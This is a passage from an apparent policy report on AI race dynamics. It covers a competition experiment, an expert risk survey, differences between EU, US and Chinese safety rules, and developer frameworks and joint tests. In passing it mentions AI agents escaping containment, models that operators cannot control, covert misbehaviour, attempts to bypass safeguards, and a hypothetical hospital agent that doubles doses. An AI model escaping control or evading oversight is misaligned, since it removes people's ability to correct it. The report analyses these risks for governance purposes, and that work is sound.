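The figure for the rival's choice applies to a player who chose Safe in the previous round. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, the chance would be about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. This is the most reliable pattern in the data, and it holds in all four regressions that include the rival's last choice. It is weaker (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the preregistered mixed-effects model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. That model may understate the effect, because a pair's baseline can itself result from the two players copying each other.

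The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. The coefficient of −0.296 means that being one step behind raises the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the model leaves out the player's first-round choice, the p-value rises to 0.113. When the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe in the previous round, the estimate changes sign, and each step ahead is associated with about 19% higher odds of an Unsafe choice. In the models that average over these situations, position has no clear effect.

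The setback rule may also have produced some of the effect. Losers never suffer a setback in the game, so a player who is far behind and expects to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk, whereas a real developer that is behind can still cause an accident.

### What the experiment can show about competition

Every participant had one rival and the same prize. Without a comparison group, the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful. It does show that people in a race tend to match each other's behaviour. This fits both the competitive-pressure mechanism and Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result that restraint can last if each side expects it from the other.

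Matching does not prove influence either, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race and the researchers did not assign rivals' choices at random. They therefore describe their coefficients as associations. A cleaner test would pair people with a computer player that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random, and tell them that its choices are random.

Also, a setback in the game cost the player money but hurt nobody else, whereas the accidents in this report mostly harm patients, passengers or the public. People might take more care when others would suffer, or less because they would not be harmed themselves. Companies and governments also differ from individuals playing for a few pounds because they have boards, lawyers and reputations, and much more time to decide.

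### Testing a common standard

None of the groups played under a safety rule. A follow-up could keep the same game and randomly assign pairs to one of two conditions. Under a common minimum, neither player could choose Unsafe two rounds in a row. The other condition would use divergent rules, with one player never allowed to choose Unsafe and the other free to choose it every round. Both conditions allow roughly the same number of Unsafe choices per pair, so comparing them would separate the effect of sharing a rule from the effect of how strict the rules are.

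The pairs with divergent rules might be safer. Against a rival who can't choose Unsafe, the free player needs only one Unsafe choice to win. With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, any further Unsafe choice lowers the free player's expected payoff. This depends on the game's payoffs, but it shows why the claim that divergent rules cause harm needs testing.

The level of the minimum matters too. Newswise's *UIowa study suggests rules requiring minimum standards lower standards to the minimum* describes a trust game in which one person could give another up to $10, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. In some pairs, the recipient had to return at least 10%, 20% or 30%, and the study suggests that such rules pull behaviour down to the minimum. Participants in the AI race chose Safe about 40% of the time with no rule. A weak minimum, say one Safe choice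 in five rounds, could therefore lower that rate if people treated it as a target.

A common standard might instead require a visible record of safe choices. The existing experiment already had one, since players saw each other's last choice, accumulated risk and position, and most choices were still Unsafe. It is unknown whether players would have chosen Unsafe more often without the record. Testing this would require a group that couldn't see the rival's choices or position, because half a step in position would reveal an Unsafe choice. More visibility won't necessarily help. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) had pairs of players buy weapons that they could use against each other, and found that deterrence worked better when players could not observe each other's stocks. A hidden weapon is a poor analogy for a skipped safety test, but the result is a reason to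 try both versions.

Experiments outside AI have included inspection and voluntary rules. In Pilisuk's *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (1984), players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons, and the other side could refuse. In *License to Cheat*, people competing at a task could choose to avoid monitoring, much as a developer can decline to join a voluntary standard.

No published experiment with human participants appears to have added a safety rule to an AI race. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a project that started in May 2023, was designed to test penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. Its project page lists one article, on incentives for auditors, and no results from those tests.

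Other studies of AI races have used role-play or language models. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that cooperation was a major challenge in its role-play games, and that races between companies emerged especially when states gave companies broad freedom and ignored the risks. These findings come from observing the games, without a comparison group. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play users, developers and regulators.

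Language models are a poor substitute for people in this game, though they would be a cheap way to try out many rules. Pham and colleagues had seven models play it. Over the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Even models with similar averages differed in how they responded to their rivals. In a comprehension test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

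### What 272 experts judged

The experiment's players risked only their own earnings, whereas the experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged harm to society. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey in repeated rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Nearly all had at least two years of relevant work experience. Among those who named an employer, about 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI.

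The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated the severity of only those they claimed to know about. Sixty-eight people claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, the study's term for AI races. For each risk they rated, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

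Experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49, assuming governments and companies carried on as usual. This was level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, the other two risks at the top of the list. They put its probability of catastrophe at 16.6%, compared with about 21% for each of the other two. When all the experts, including those from other fields, picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

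The extent of agreement among the experts is less clear. The researchers counted a consensus when at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median and most equalled the median, but they applied this test only to questions about who was vulnerable and who was responsible. On severity, they report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% interval around the 16.6% figure, 12.0% to 21.6%, describes uncertainty about the average, and individual experts' answers can differ by far more.

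### What the experts said about standards

The experts assigned high responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey put the last three in one category, so the rating doesn't show how much the experts expected from standards in particular. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which measures would work.

The researchers did ask for a second set of estimates, assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce risks. The estimated probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. The experts may have thought that competition was relatively easy to reduce. But the survey did not define these efforts, so one expert may have imagined common standards and another a tax or a research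 grant. The researchers also note that risks with high starting estimates had more room to fall.

In the published comments, one expert suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company, through which they could police each other, share safety research and set minimum standards. Governments could encourage this by making it easier to share incident reports. The same expert was less sure that anything similar would work between countries. Another warned that racing leads large developers to lobby for deregulation or create their own de facto standards. The researchers selected a few comments for each risk, so readers cannot tell how many of the 68 experts shared either view.

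### Why expert judgement is weak evidence on causes

The survey's definition of competitive dynamics included the causal link that this report is trying to test, that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts read this definition and then judged how much harm would follow. An expert who doubted the link could give a low rating, but the survey had no question about the link itself, or about whether differences between countries' rules make it stronger.

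Experts can also agree because they have read the same papers. Many will know the race models, and the feedback between rounds showed them each other's reasoning. Agreement among 68 people is then much weaker evidence than 68 independent observations would be. The experiment and the survey aren't fully independent either, since Han is an author of both.

The experts' numbers can be checked against little history, because no AI race has yet ended in the kind of catastrophe they were estimating. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The 16.6% therefore measures concern among specialists more than it estimates how often races end badly.

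A survey could provide better evidence if the experts predicted the result of an experiment before anyone ran it. For example, they could predict whether pairs under a common minimum choose Unsafe less often than pairs under divergent rules. Researchers could then see whose understanding of competition was right.

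## How national AI safety rules differ, and whether competition weakens them

Unlike the players in the race experiment, who had no safety rules to follow, real developers face many, which depend on where they work and sell. Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024) compared national rules in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* and found that they varied from country to country, even though China, the EU and the United States had all joined a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley in 2023. Two countries could both require testing but differ on the details.

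In late 2026 the three still differ on four basic points:

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Systemic risks of the most advanced general-purpose models; high-risk systems from December 2027 | No general federal requirement; voluntary tests focus on national security | Generative AI services for the public, largely for banned content |
| Who checks | The developer; the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation | Federal agencies, by agreement; auditors that companies hire | The developer, then the internet regulator |
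| Required reports | Serious incidents; notice that an advanced model is in development | Critical safety incidents, under state laws | Serious incidents |
| Testing before release | Some duties apply, but lawyers dispute their reach | Voluntary access for the government; a voluntary accord covers training | The 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services open to the public |

### Binding rules in the European Union

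The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks (European Commission question-and-answer page). It must also document its safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, 2026).

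These duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not penalise developers that ignored them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU and can restrict the model's access to the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that these rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters.

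The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers work on a model that nobody outside the company uses yet. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that the Act exempts some research and that lawyers disagree about its reach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites anonymous sources who thought a company could still be at fault for assessing risks badly during internal research.

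The EU has postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the hospital agent from Section 1 counted as high-risk, its maker would have no testing duty under this part of the Act until the applicable date, though other laws on medical products might apply.

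### Voluntary testing in the United States

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and sets no standard that a model must meet. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order gives the access period no evaluative purpose beyond identifying covered models.

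The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, does broader testing under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do.

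Outsiders know little about either process. The White House completed the voluntary framework in August but does not plan to publish it. Only participating companies will see the details, leaving US allies and uninvited companies to guess, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders can't learn the evaluation criteria or the reasoning behind the outcomes.

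Some secrecy makes sense for cyber tests, because developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the thresholds and the scoring method. Because these are now secret too, a European official who hears that a model is "covered" can't tell which test results led to that label. This is the problem of incomparable tests from Section 1, caused here as much by secrecy as by differences in rules.

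Developers can also feel pressure to comply with a voluntary system. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June. The controls effectively took the models off the market, and the government worked with Anthropic on their security before they returned. After that, a developer may not feel free to refuse a test, so comparing only legal texts makes the United States look more permissive than it is.

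The accord of September 2026, which Gan modelled as a rise in safety effort, adds four layers of control: controls on the model during training and deployment, an internal team that verifies them, an outside auditor, and a board committee (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In December the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the accord has no formal enforcement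 mechanism.

A voluntary American accord explicitly covers training, while lawyers still argue about how far a binding European law applies to that stage. But the accord calls for internal standards, so six companies could each comply differently.

In the United States, reporting duties come from state laws. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New York gives developers about 72 hours to notify the authorities. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, mentions both laws. Congress might override some state rules. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft that would do so temporarily.

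### Laws and technical standards in China

China sets binding rules for particular kinds of AI and adds detailed technical standards, which IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026) calls a "law plus standard" approach. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, specifies the test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

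That is more precise than anything in the public part of the American system. But many of the questions concern politically sensitive or otherwise banned content, so passing is weak evidence that an agent won't double a dose. The 2023 rules also exempt developers that do not offer their service to the public, which leaves out most testing before release.

Newer Chinese documents come closer to addressing accidents. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires risk assessments. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* lists official opinions from May on the development of AI agents (Buza and Giardini, 2026) and version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). Nannini and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act has no legal category for agents because it regulates AI systems by what they do. Earlier versions of the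 Chinese framework were guidance, not law, so the difference between China and the EU may be smaller in practice than on paper.

### Two definitions of risk

Two careful assessors can disagree about the same system because they define risk differently. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment.

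Suppose the hospital agent handles 10,000 long orders a year and doubles a dose in 5% of them. Pharmacists catch 490 of the 500 errors, but ten patients receive a double dose and two of them suffer serious harm. The company expects to pay €150,000 in compensation to each of those two, or €300,000 in total. If its objective is to keep such losses below €1 million a year, it would judge the hazard acceptable.

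Under the AI Act's definition, the company's finances don't matter. The Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. A simple dose limit in the software would prevent the errors that seriously harm two patients a year, so the hazard fails the Act's test until the company adds the limit.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the agent leaked confidential prices to a competitor, that could be a grave risk to the company's objectives without endangering anyone's health, safety or rights.

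Under ISO's definition of risk, a company can make patient safety one of its objectives. ISO's management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, separately requires an assessment of how a system could affect individuals and society. The two assessments may then agree. But a regulator who reads only that a company found the risk acceptable cannot tell which definition it used. European standards bodies are drafting their own risk-management standard for the Act, so the ambiguity should shrink in Europe once companies adopt it.

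### How governments could affect each other's rules

A simple game shows when the race to the bottom that Cihon feared would happen. Suppose that two countries can each be strict or lax, and that being lax costs a country h in extra harm. If only one is lax, it takes a share m of the other's AI industry, which is worth V. Loosening then pays whenever

mV > h,

whatever the other country does. Both countries loosen, neither gains any industry, and both suffer the harm. With V at €10 billion and h at €300 million, this happens if more than 3% of the industry would move. A government that ignores harm to foreigners has a lower h and loosens sooner.

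Strict rules can also spread. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the "Brussels effect", in which a company follows the strictest large market's rules everywhere because separate versions would cost more. Apple did this with its chargers after the EU required USB-C sockets. Rules on testing seem more likely to spread this way than rules on output. A developer can switch a content filter on in one country and off in another, but it will probably repair a fault for all its customers at once, as in the hospital example in Section 1. The Brussels effect doesn't occur if a company would rather leave the strict market, or if it sells an untested version elsewhere first.

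A lax country can endanger strict ones even if no developer moves and no government changes its rules. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. Everyone floods if the water tops the lowest stretch, so money that anyone else spends on a higher wall is wasted. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

The risk of a global AI accident can depend mostly on the least careful country, because any country can cause one. Suppose that nine countries each have a 0.1% chance a year of an accident that harms the whole world, and a tenth country has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.999^9 × 0.95, or about 5.9%. Halving the risk in all nine strict countries lowers this to 5.4%, while halving it in the lax country lowers it to 3.4%. The strict countries would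 therefore gain far more from a minimum standard that binds the tenth country than from tightening their own rules further.

This reasoning applies only to harm that crosses borders. A doubled dose mostly hurts patients in the country that allowed the agent, and a strict neighbour can protect its patients by keeping the agent out. The reasoning also applies only if the country with weak rules has developers who can build dangerous systems. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Weak rules in either would matter much more to the rest of the world than weak rules in a country with few such machines, unless developers moved to that country.

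### Have governments loosened AI rules to compete?

Governments worry that competition weakens AI safety rules. At the United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026, the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. The evidence that such a race is under way is mixed.

The clearest cases come from the United States. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues see this as a move toward the commercial interests of American AI companies and a signal to attract investment. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of a draft order on AI security at short notice, saying that it must not "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order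 he signed in June as nearly identical. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports one important change. The final order cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

A head of government cited the country's lead in AI, and the next version of the rule was weaker, as the theory that competition weakens safety rules predicts. But the 90-day period was never in force, and even the weaker order added new oversight. Companies might also have lobbied for a shorter period even if they had no foreign rivals.

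Over a longer period, US policy both loosened and tightened while the rivalry with China continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the testing agreements of May 2026 a sharp change from an approach that put speed first to beat China. The export controls, the accord and a federal investigation into several AI companies followed within months. Competition alone therefore can't explain the tightening, and more capable models and the summer's incidents probably explain more of it.

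It is harder to tell whether competition led the EU to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, ten months after Trump's first order, and presented the wider package as a way to cut costs for European businesses. That timing fits a race to the bottom. But the proposal tied the new dates to whether technical standards and assessment bodies were ready, and the standards were late. The same package banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and it left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. If that pressure played a part, it came from a trade dispute between governments rather than a contest to attract developers.

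American states do not appear to be undercutting each other on AI safety, even though developers can move between states more easily than between countries. California is home to many of the leading developers and so has the most to lose if they leave, yet it passed one of the country's main laws on frontier models. California and New York have also coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

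### Products withheld and work moved

Companies have kept products out of markets with strict rules. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Google and Meta had earlier pulled out of China because they would not comply with its censorship laws. A company's stated reason may be partly a bargaining position, because delaying a product gives customers a reason to complain about the law. The European cases still show that the Brussels effect has limits, and Lancieri and colleagues think it is unlikely to make European AI rules global in the near future.

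Nobody seems to have measured how such delays affect safety. Users in the strict market avoid a new product's early faults, but they may turn to a worse product instead. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion held weeks after the US government's hold on Fable 5, in which participants observed that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. It is unknown whether those firms ended up with more or less reliable systems.

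There is even less evidence that developers move their work to countries with lax rules. According to IBTimes UK, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned that development could shift to places with lighter rules and the products could then return to users elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues wrote that American deregulation "may serve as an invitation" to relocate. Both are predictions, and there appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer relocating to escape a safety rule.

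One reason may be that developers gain little by relocating. The EU's rules on general-purpose models, like the Texas law in Section 1, apply to any company that offers its product in the jurisdiction. A developer would also have to move engineers and secure computing power, while a shipowner only has to register a vessel under another flag. Most leading developers were already in the United States or China before the EU wrote its rules. The share of the industry that would move, m, is therefore probably small for AI at present.

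The gap in the evidence matters most for containment rules, which can depend on where a laboratory is. A company could run its riskiest tests in a country with weaker rules without moving its headquarters, and few outsiders would know, because companies rarely publish where they train and test unreleased models.

### Agreement on the gravest risks

Some observers think that countries increasingly agree on AI safety despite their different rules. The GCSP article argues that the major powers share four fears: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control. It also finds that these powers are moving toward the same measures: extra scrutiny for models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 operations or more, tests before release, and prompt incident reports. In September 2026, 20 governments and the EU adopted a joint call for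 control of frontier AI models.

This agreement is less helpful on accidents than it sounds, because the first three fears are mainly about misuse. The fourth is mainly about accidents, but the article calls it the most debated of the four. The article's example of cooperation between Washington and Beijing, a planned protocol to keep advanced models away from terrorists, also concerns misuse.

The shared measures differ in their details. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bottom of the proposed range, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would have extra duties in Europe and none under the proposal. The largest models probably exceed every threshold, so this is mostly a problem for developers of slightly smaller models. The article's examples on testing include a voluntary American framework that concentrates on cyber capabilities, a policy from a laboratory in Shanghai,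 and European law. These governments and laboratories may agree that someone should test a model before release without agreeing on which test to use or what to do after a bad result.

### Differences that do no harm, or help

Lancieri and colleagues use the term "benign fragmentation" for a situation in which countries keep different rules but companies still operate across borders. They think it can work when compliance is fairly cheap and economies of scale matter little. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) goes further and argues that regional governance outperforms universal frameworks. It compares rules by function, so two differently worded rules would count as equivalent if they did the same job.

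Different tests can also catch more faults. Suppose two countries each use a test that misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. If the countries use the same test, both will miss any fault it cannot detect. Using different tests helps only if each country learns what the other found, so this is a reason to share results as well as to keep tests different. Much of the benefit is lost when a framework is not published.

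Harmonising national rules could also reduce safety. Lancieri and colleagues fear that companies could push every government toward the same weak rules.

### Compliance costs and accidents

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, warns that incompatible rules could "increase compliance costs and weaken governance". The claim about costs is much easier to support. A company that sells in Europe, the United States and China has to deal with three systems, and some companies can no longer run a single compliance programme. Higher costs do not in themselves show that divergent rules are dangerous, though critics often treat them as evidence of it.

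Even the cost is only partly due to differences between countries. Nannini and colleagues set out a twelve-step compliance process for AI agent makers that sell in the EU, who may have to follow data protection, cybersecurity, product liability and other EU laws alongside the AI Act. Much of that work would remain even if every country copied the AI Act.

The argument that differing rules directly cause harm is weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* argues that the patchwork of AI standards creates and worsens harm across borders. Its example is cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because their makers trained them on data from rich ones. The harm is real, but it comes from unrepresentative training data, and would also occur between two countries with identical rules that didn't cover training data. A shared requirement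 to test on local patients could help, and so could a strict rule in the importing country alone.

Compliance costs could lead to accidents if companies cover them by cutting safety work. They could also prevent accidents if the extra paperwork delays a release and engineers use the time to find faults. Comparing a company's spending on safety tests before and after it enters a second market would help show which happens more often.

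## How developers' safety policies and tests differ

National laws leave much of the detail of AI testing to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published them.

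Developers' safety policies change quickly, so any comparison of them may be out of date within months. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. METR also lists a version 3.4.

### Three thresholds for one risk

Several frameworks cover the risk that AI will automate AI research, in which case capabilities could grow faster than people could check them. At the end of 2025, three developers set different thresholds for this risk. Anthropic's was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's was a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind's was a model whose use had already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

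A model could meet one of these thresholds and not the others. Suppose a coding assistant saves every engineer hours a day but needs correcting several times a day. It might well meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's, because it can't do the whole job alone. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on how much faster the field moved, which also depends on how much computing power is available. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for automated AI research. The updated version is in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), along with another threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

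The safeguards differed too. At these thresholds, both Anthropic and OpenAI required stronger security against theft of the model's weights, which mainly prevents misuse by the thief. Anthropic also required a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, which is closer to accident prevention.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a more recent comparison. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and averaged their grades. These are the comments that bear most on loss of control, where a system acts in ways its developer can't correct:

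| | Thresholds | Tests | Who can halt or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In words, without numbers | Solid tests of autonomous research and of covert misbehaviour | Promises outside audits, but has weakened its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | Not measurable enough | Broad, with strong outside testing, but some checks come after wide internal use | Leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group |
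| Google DeepMind | Not measurable enough | Framework now covers misaligned models and internal use | Unclear whether any internal body can halt a release without the executives |
| xAI | Effectively non-binding | No data on ability to do AI research | No procedure links a crossed threshold to the release decision |

The last column probably matters most for accidents. If the people who can override a safety committee are also responsible for the company's revenue, the framework gives little protection when a test result is bad and a rival is about to release a model, which is the situation it was written for. Companies may need some way to override the committee, since committees make mistakes too. But they could require anyone who uses it to publish the decision and the reasons.

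The index's grades for safety frameworks provide a rough check on whether these differences follow national borders. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− and DeepSeek an F. On the index's own scale, the five American-owned companies average 1.9 and the three Chinese companies 0.5. That gap of about 1.5 is slightly smaller than the 1.7 between Anthropic and xAI, both American. Mistral, from France, got an F despite the EU's binding rules. The grades are harsh on Chinese companies partly because the panel was looking for published frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba rely on government regulation instead. Even so, giving every country the same law would leave much of the variation in place unless that law also specified what a framework must contain.

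### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now say that whether they pause will depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

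OpenAI included an early clause of this kind in its April 2025 framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These clauses are some of the most direct evidence for the competitive-pressure mechanism, because companies have accounted for this pressure in their own rules. But the clauses show what companies expect to do, and a company may never use them.

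The reasoning behind the clause fits misuse much better than accidents. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone build a weapon, criminals can use that one, so a second company's safeguards prevent little extra harm. But if a rival sells a hospital agent that doubles doses, a second faulty agent harms more patients in other hospitals. A rival's lack of accident safeguards therefore doesn't justify a company relaxing its own.

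If every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one could loosen the rules for all of them. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side's threat to stop holding back can keep both careful, only if each can see what the other is doing.

### One model in three government laboratories

Government institutes have measured how much the choice of test procedure affects results. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B as a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They used public tests on which good models already scored well, because they wanted to study the testing process.

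Teams from Singapore, the UK and the United States tested a model on a set of school maths problems. Their first results differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore lowest at 89.9%. The teams shared their code and read each other's transcripts, and traced the gap to the software that picked out the model's final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the United States.

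Teams in the UK, Singapore and the United States got different scores from the same model on a reading test because they prompted it differently. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the text, so a model that always gives an answer loses points. The UK team gave the model basic instructions and no worked examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions, which raised the score to 82.7. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the UK and Singapore.

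The gap in maths scores came from technical faults, and sharing code was enough to remove it. The gap in reading scores came from choices about instructions that each team could defend. Careful instructions show the most a model can do, which is the right thing to measure for a dangerous ability, while basic instructions better indicate what an ordinary user will get. The institutes would have to agree on the purpose of the test before their scores could be comparable.

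Running one model through two countries' protocols is close to the check that Section 1 proposed for hidden hazards, but no release decision depended on the scores and neither test measured safety. The group now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) and has published guidance on how to run, track and debug an evaluation.

### Joint tests of agents

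*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the network's second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. The network's members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Both people and an AI judge scored the answers.

The third exercise tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests on anonymised models. In one set, British, EU and Australian teams gave two models 40 hard hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

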